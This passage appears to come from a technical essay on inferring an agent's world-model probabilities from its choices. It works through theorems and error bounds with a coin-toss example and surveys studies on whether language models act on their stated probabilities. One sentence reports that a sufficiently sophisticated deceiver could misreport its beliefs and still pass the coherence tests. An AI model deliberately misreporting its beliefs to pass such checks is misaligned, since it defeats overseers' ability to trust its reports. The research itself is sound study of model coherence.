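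The failure rate δ measures how far the agent may fall short. If the best possible chance of reaching a goal is 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must have a chance of at least 0.6. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to some depth, although the proof uses only a small family of goals. In the example, each of them gives the robot two ways to succeed:

- Press the red button, then toss the coin 20 times and get at most k heads.
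- Press the blue button, then toss the coin 20 times and get more than k heads.

(In the paper, the buttons are just two of the agent's ordinary actions.) The button commits the robot to one side, so an observer only needs to see its first action. There is no time limit, so the robot can always get back to the table, and the rest of the room doesn't affect its chances. They depend only on k and on the coin. For a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, they are:

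| k | Chance of at most k heads | Chance of more than k heads | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.762 | Blue |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.584 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.608 | 0.392 | Red |
| 7 | 0.772 | 0.228 | Red |

The best robot switches to red at k = 6, which gives an estimate of 6/20, or 0.30. The exact match is partly luck, because the robot would switch at 6 for any probability between about 0.28 and 0.33. The number k plays the same role as q in the lottery, and an observer can again find the switch by repeatedly halving the range, which takes five questions for 20 tosses or eight for 200.

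A robot with a failure rate of δ = 0.25 must switch at the same point. If it pressed red at k = 5, it would have a 0.416 chance when 0.584 was available. That is 71% of the best chance, which is less than the 75% it needs. A robot with δ = 0.3 needs only 70%, so it could press red at k = 5, which would lower the estimate to 0.25.

### How precise the estimate is

Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

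√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the depth of the goals and not the number of tosses. Each toss takes two steps, one to go to the table and toss the coin and one to see the result, and the button takes one more. A goal with N tosses therefore has a depth of 2N + 1, and the bound becomes

√[p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.25, this is 0.12 at 20 tosses and 0.04 at 200. Mistaking n for the number of tosses would give 0.17 instead of 0.12.

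Even a very poor agent's choices can be informative if its goals involve enough tosses. At δ = 0.9 and 200 tosses, the error is still at most about 0.10, because with many tosses one option is usually almost certain to succeed and the other almost certain to fail. For example, a coin that lands heads 30% of the time has about one chance in a thousand of giving more than 80 heads in 200 tosses, so a robot that pressed blue at k = 80 would fail even this lenient standard.

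Rare events are harder to measure. If an outcome has less than a 3.4% chance per toss, 20 tosses will more likely than not produce none, so the estimate is 0. Distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand chance from zero requires goals with about 700 tosses.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned about the environment by wandering through it for between 500 and 10,000 steps, then planned using what they had learned. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked on average:

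| Mean error of the extracted probabilities | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal depth 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Goal depth 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| Goal depth 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goals' depth beyond about 50 hardly reduced the error, but giving the agents more experience did. The procedure had probably already recovered the agents' beliefs, and the remaining error was in the beliefs themselves. After 500 steps, an agent had tried each combination of state and action only about five times. The test was fairly easy, though, because each agent chose its actions by consulting an explicit model of the environment. It is weaker evidence about agents whose knowledge is spread through a neural network.

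### Agents that randomize and agents that specialize

The theorem assumes a deterministic agent, but a language model usually samples its answers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because a robot that picks a button by tossing its own fair coin succeeds half the time, whatever the chances of the two sides of the coin on the table. It therefore always succeeds at least half as often as the best robot, without knowing anything about the coin on the table.

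Below that limit, the observer records which button the robot presses more often for each k. With L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)] and N tosses, the error is at most

√[2p(1 − p)L/N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

At p = 0.3 and δ = 0.25, L is ln 3, or 1.10. At 20 tosses the three terms are 0.152, 0.037 and 0.050, which total 0.24. At 200 tosses the total is 0.06. These are worst-case limits, and the error in the worked example is smaller. A robot with δ = 0.25 can favour either button only at k = 5 and k = 6, so the estimate must be 0.20, 0.25 or 0.30.

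Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A deterministic robot could be asked to choose between getting one head in one toss and getting several tails in a row. With the 30% coin, the chance of three tails in a row is 0.343 and the chance of four is 0.240, so the best robot chooses three tails over one head, but one head over four tails. These two choices show that the probability of heads is between 0.276 and 0.318. Goals like these would be easier to put to a language model than a comparison of binomial sums.

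The result for randomizing agents holds even if the robot can't see where it is. With no time limit, it can wander at random until it has tossed the coin often enough, and its choice of button still depends on the coin's odds. Cifuentes finds this somewhat counterintuitive and notes that a time penalty might make the result false.

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent is not perfectly optimal and chooses its actions using only the current state and the goal, its performance must fall below any fixed standard once goals are deep enough. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time, asking the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n trials. An optimal agent switches from r to r + 1 when the probability of success, p, passes (r + 1)/(n + 1).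 With 20 tosses of the 30% coin, it prefers six heads to both five and seven, which places p between 6/21 and 7/21. The estimate is the midpoint, 6.5/21, or about 0.31.

For transitions that pass their test, the error is at most

1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ),

if δ is below 1/2. The table compares the three guarantees at p = 0.3.

| Largest possible error | δ = 0.01, 20 tosses | δ = 0.01, 200 tosses | δ = 0.25, 20 tosses | δ = 0.25, 200 tosses |
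|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, deterministic agent | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Cifuentes, randomizing agent | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Lu and colleagues, transitions that pass | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The guarantee for individual transitions is by far the best when the agent is nearly perfect, but more tosses barely improve it when the agent is careless. Near the most likely count, r and r + 1 successes are almost equally probable, so the agent loses very little by choosing the wrong one.

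This method is seriously limited for behavioural extraction because the observer must already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it. A transition passes only if that probability is consistent with the agent's choices. The method is useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, but it can't uncover a forecast that nobody knows. This check also makes the paper's experiments less impressive than they look. The error fell with goal depth for transitions that passed and stayed high without the filter, but a transition whose true probability agrees with the agent's choices is almost bound to have a low error.

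A maze with 625 states gave more independent evidence. The agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when both were at transitions that had passed, but it often got stuck in loops when the researchers put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

### What defeats extraction

All of these methods fail if the agent's choice doesn't respond to the goal. A robot that always presses red produces an estimate of 0 whatever the coin's odds, and one that always presses blue produces an estimate of 1. The models that kept choosing their trained side whatever value the prompt described had this defect. An observer can detect it by swapping the buttons, since a robot that responds to the goal will swap its answers too. A tuned model that always says "heads" when asked to predict the toss may still pass this test, but the methods fail if it also says "heads" when offered a better bet.

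Incompetence also prevents us from extracting a model's beliefs, though less obviously. A language model might estimate a coin's odds well but misjudge whether six heads in 20 tosses are likely. Its switching point would reflect both its belief about the coin and its mistakes in arithmetic.

Richens and colleagues also prove that goals an agent must achieve on its next step are never enough alone to reveal its probabilities. If an agent always takes the action most likely to produce a given result immediately, its choices rank the actions but are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single probability. Their proof uses the case where all actions have the same chances of leading to each state. Every action is then equally good for every immediate goal, so any pattern of choices is optimal, whatever those chances are.

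In the argument about bets, seven one-step choices between a coin and a lottery fixed the coin's probability within 1/128 because the observer knew the lottery's odds. If an agent prefers the coin to a 69% lottery but prefers a 71% lottery to the coin, the three options can't all have the same chance of winning. Without a known lottery, a one-step choice shows only that one unknown chance is at least as large as another. Longer goals don't need a lottery because repetition provides a scale. For any probability p of heads, the chance of four tails in a row is (1 − p)⁴.

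### True odds and believed odds

The theorem defines competence by how often the agent actually succeeds, so it recovers the environment's true probabilities. Suppose a robot wrongly believes that a coin is fair when it lands heads 70% of the time. With 20 tosses, the robot would switch buttons at k = 10, and the estimate would be 0.5. This correctly reflects the robot's belief, but the theorem doesn't cover it. At k = 10 the robot bets on at most 10 heads, which has only a 5% chance, so it is badly incompetent by the theorem's standard.

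Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure recovers an agent's own beliefs if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The bound is the same, but δ now measures how consistently the agent follows that model. This is the version we need for reading a language model's forecasts, because a forecast can be wrong. But it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is much of what we wanted to find out. An observer also can't measure δ directly, because it now depends on how often a robot would succeed if its beliefs were true, and only its actual success rate is observable.

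Older results make stronger assumptions. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if maximizing expected utility under a unique set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to assign such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, so assigning them doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. Lu and colleagues prove a related limit, that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

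An observer can check whether a single probability explains a model's choices across many different bets on a coin. If it does, that probability is a credence about the coin. It would be a forecast of text only if the bets were about what someone will write.

### Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

There is little evidence from language models. The experiments by Richens and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues used small artificial worlds, and Cifuentes's results are purely mathematical. Researchers have tested language models on decisions with stated payoffs, but the studies below compare those decisions with probabilities the models state in words, not with their token probabilities. None of them tests the same model before and after preference tuning, so they can't show whether tuning damaged the link between belief and choice.

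The broadest test is the one by Smolin and Wilder, who fitted one hidden number to a model's 16 responses about each case. They used nine models and three kinds of case: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Twelve of the prompts described the same four decisions in three ways. For example, these three instructions all call for the same choice:

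- Act if the probability is above 20%.
- Take a bet that gains four points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't.
- Treat a missed case as four times as costly as a false alarm.

For the most capable models, a rule learned from two of these wordings almost perfectly separated the cases where the model acted under the third wording from those where it didn't. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. This could be sensible risk aversion, but it would distort a probability inferred from their bets. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined for this effect, mostly didn't show it.

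In the same study, a single stated probability from the best models predicted their other responses over 90% as well as all the remaining responses combined. If a model is this coherent, asking it for a probability takes far fewer queries than offering it a series of bets. Bets would be most useful when someone suspects that training has distorted the stated probability.

These decisions also measure only the low end of the probability scale, because the four thresholds were 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. They can separate a belief of 7% from one of 15%, but a model that follows the instructions exactly would act in all twelve cases whether it believed 40% or 70%. The stated probability set the scale of the hidden number, so the study doesn't show that choices alone would have recovered that number.

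The questions in a series should share the same context, as another experiment shows. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. Asking seven halving questions in seven separate runs could therefore mix several different beliefs.

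The prizes offered in these prompts may have little effect on a chatbot's choices, since it has no obvious use for them. Yamin and colleagues assume nothing about a model's preferences in their study of clinical decisions. They gave 200 cases from each of four medical settings to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each case, the models stated a probability and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

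The researchers tested whether a model's decisions carry information that its stated probabilities lack. Adding the decision to the stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. The reductions for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance, although a more sensitive test found some extra information for every model in every setting.

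Their other test checks whether, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift consistently towards treating the patient as ill. The choices clearly shifted this way in 9 of 16 combinations of model and setting, and clearly failed to in one. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent which passes both tests behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities. They add that passing doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

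Small models do much worse, as Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They tested six tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from 20 datasets. In one case, the model must decide whether to offer support to a student who has failed every course so far. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if it thinks the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. They presented each case with five pairs of costs and eight wordings.

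When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response, compared with the half expected from deciding at random. For three of the models, writing out the reasoning first cut the rate to between 5% and 8%. The contradictions in direct answers may therefore come more from difficulty calculating than from having no belief.

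Mentioning payoffs also changed the stated probabilities, although the evidence about each case was the same. In direct answers, the shift was between 0.16 and 0.24 after allowing for random variation. Offering a bet may therefore change the belief it is meant to measure. In the clinical study, however, telling the models that their forecasts would be scored by squared error made little difference to any of them except Llama.

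The small models also often failed to detect when the prompt left out a cost. When answering directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. An observer can infer a probability from a choice only by knowing the stakes, so if a model guesses a missing cost, the observer may mistake that guess for a belief about the event.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on decisions that followed from the models' own earlier probabilities, without showing them the true outcomes. Training on direct answers reduced the shift in beliefs to between 0.02 and 0.12. Decisions also became more coherent, including in subject areas left out of the training. But when the models faced a class of payoff descriptions that was not in the training, 16% to 43% of their direct decisions still contradicted their stated probabilities.

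Stated forecasts can also be inconsistent with each other. If a model would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 40 cents for one that pays $1 on tails, someone could sell it both for $1.10 and pay out only $1 however the coin lands. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the largest such profit from models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. The calculation doesn't require knowing the outcomes. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. A bettor who offered such a model different tickets could therefore infer a different probability for the same event.
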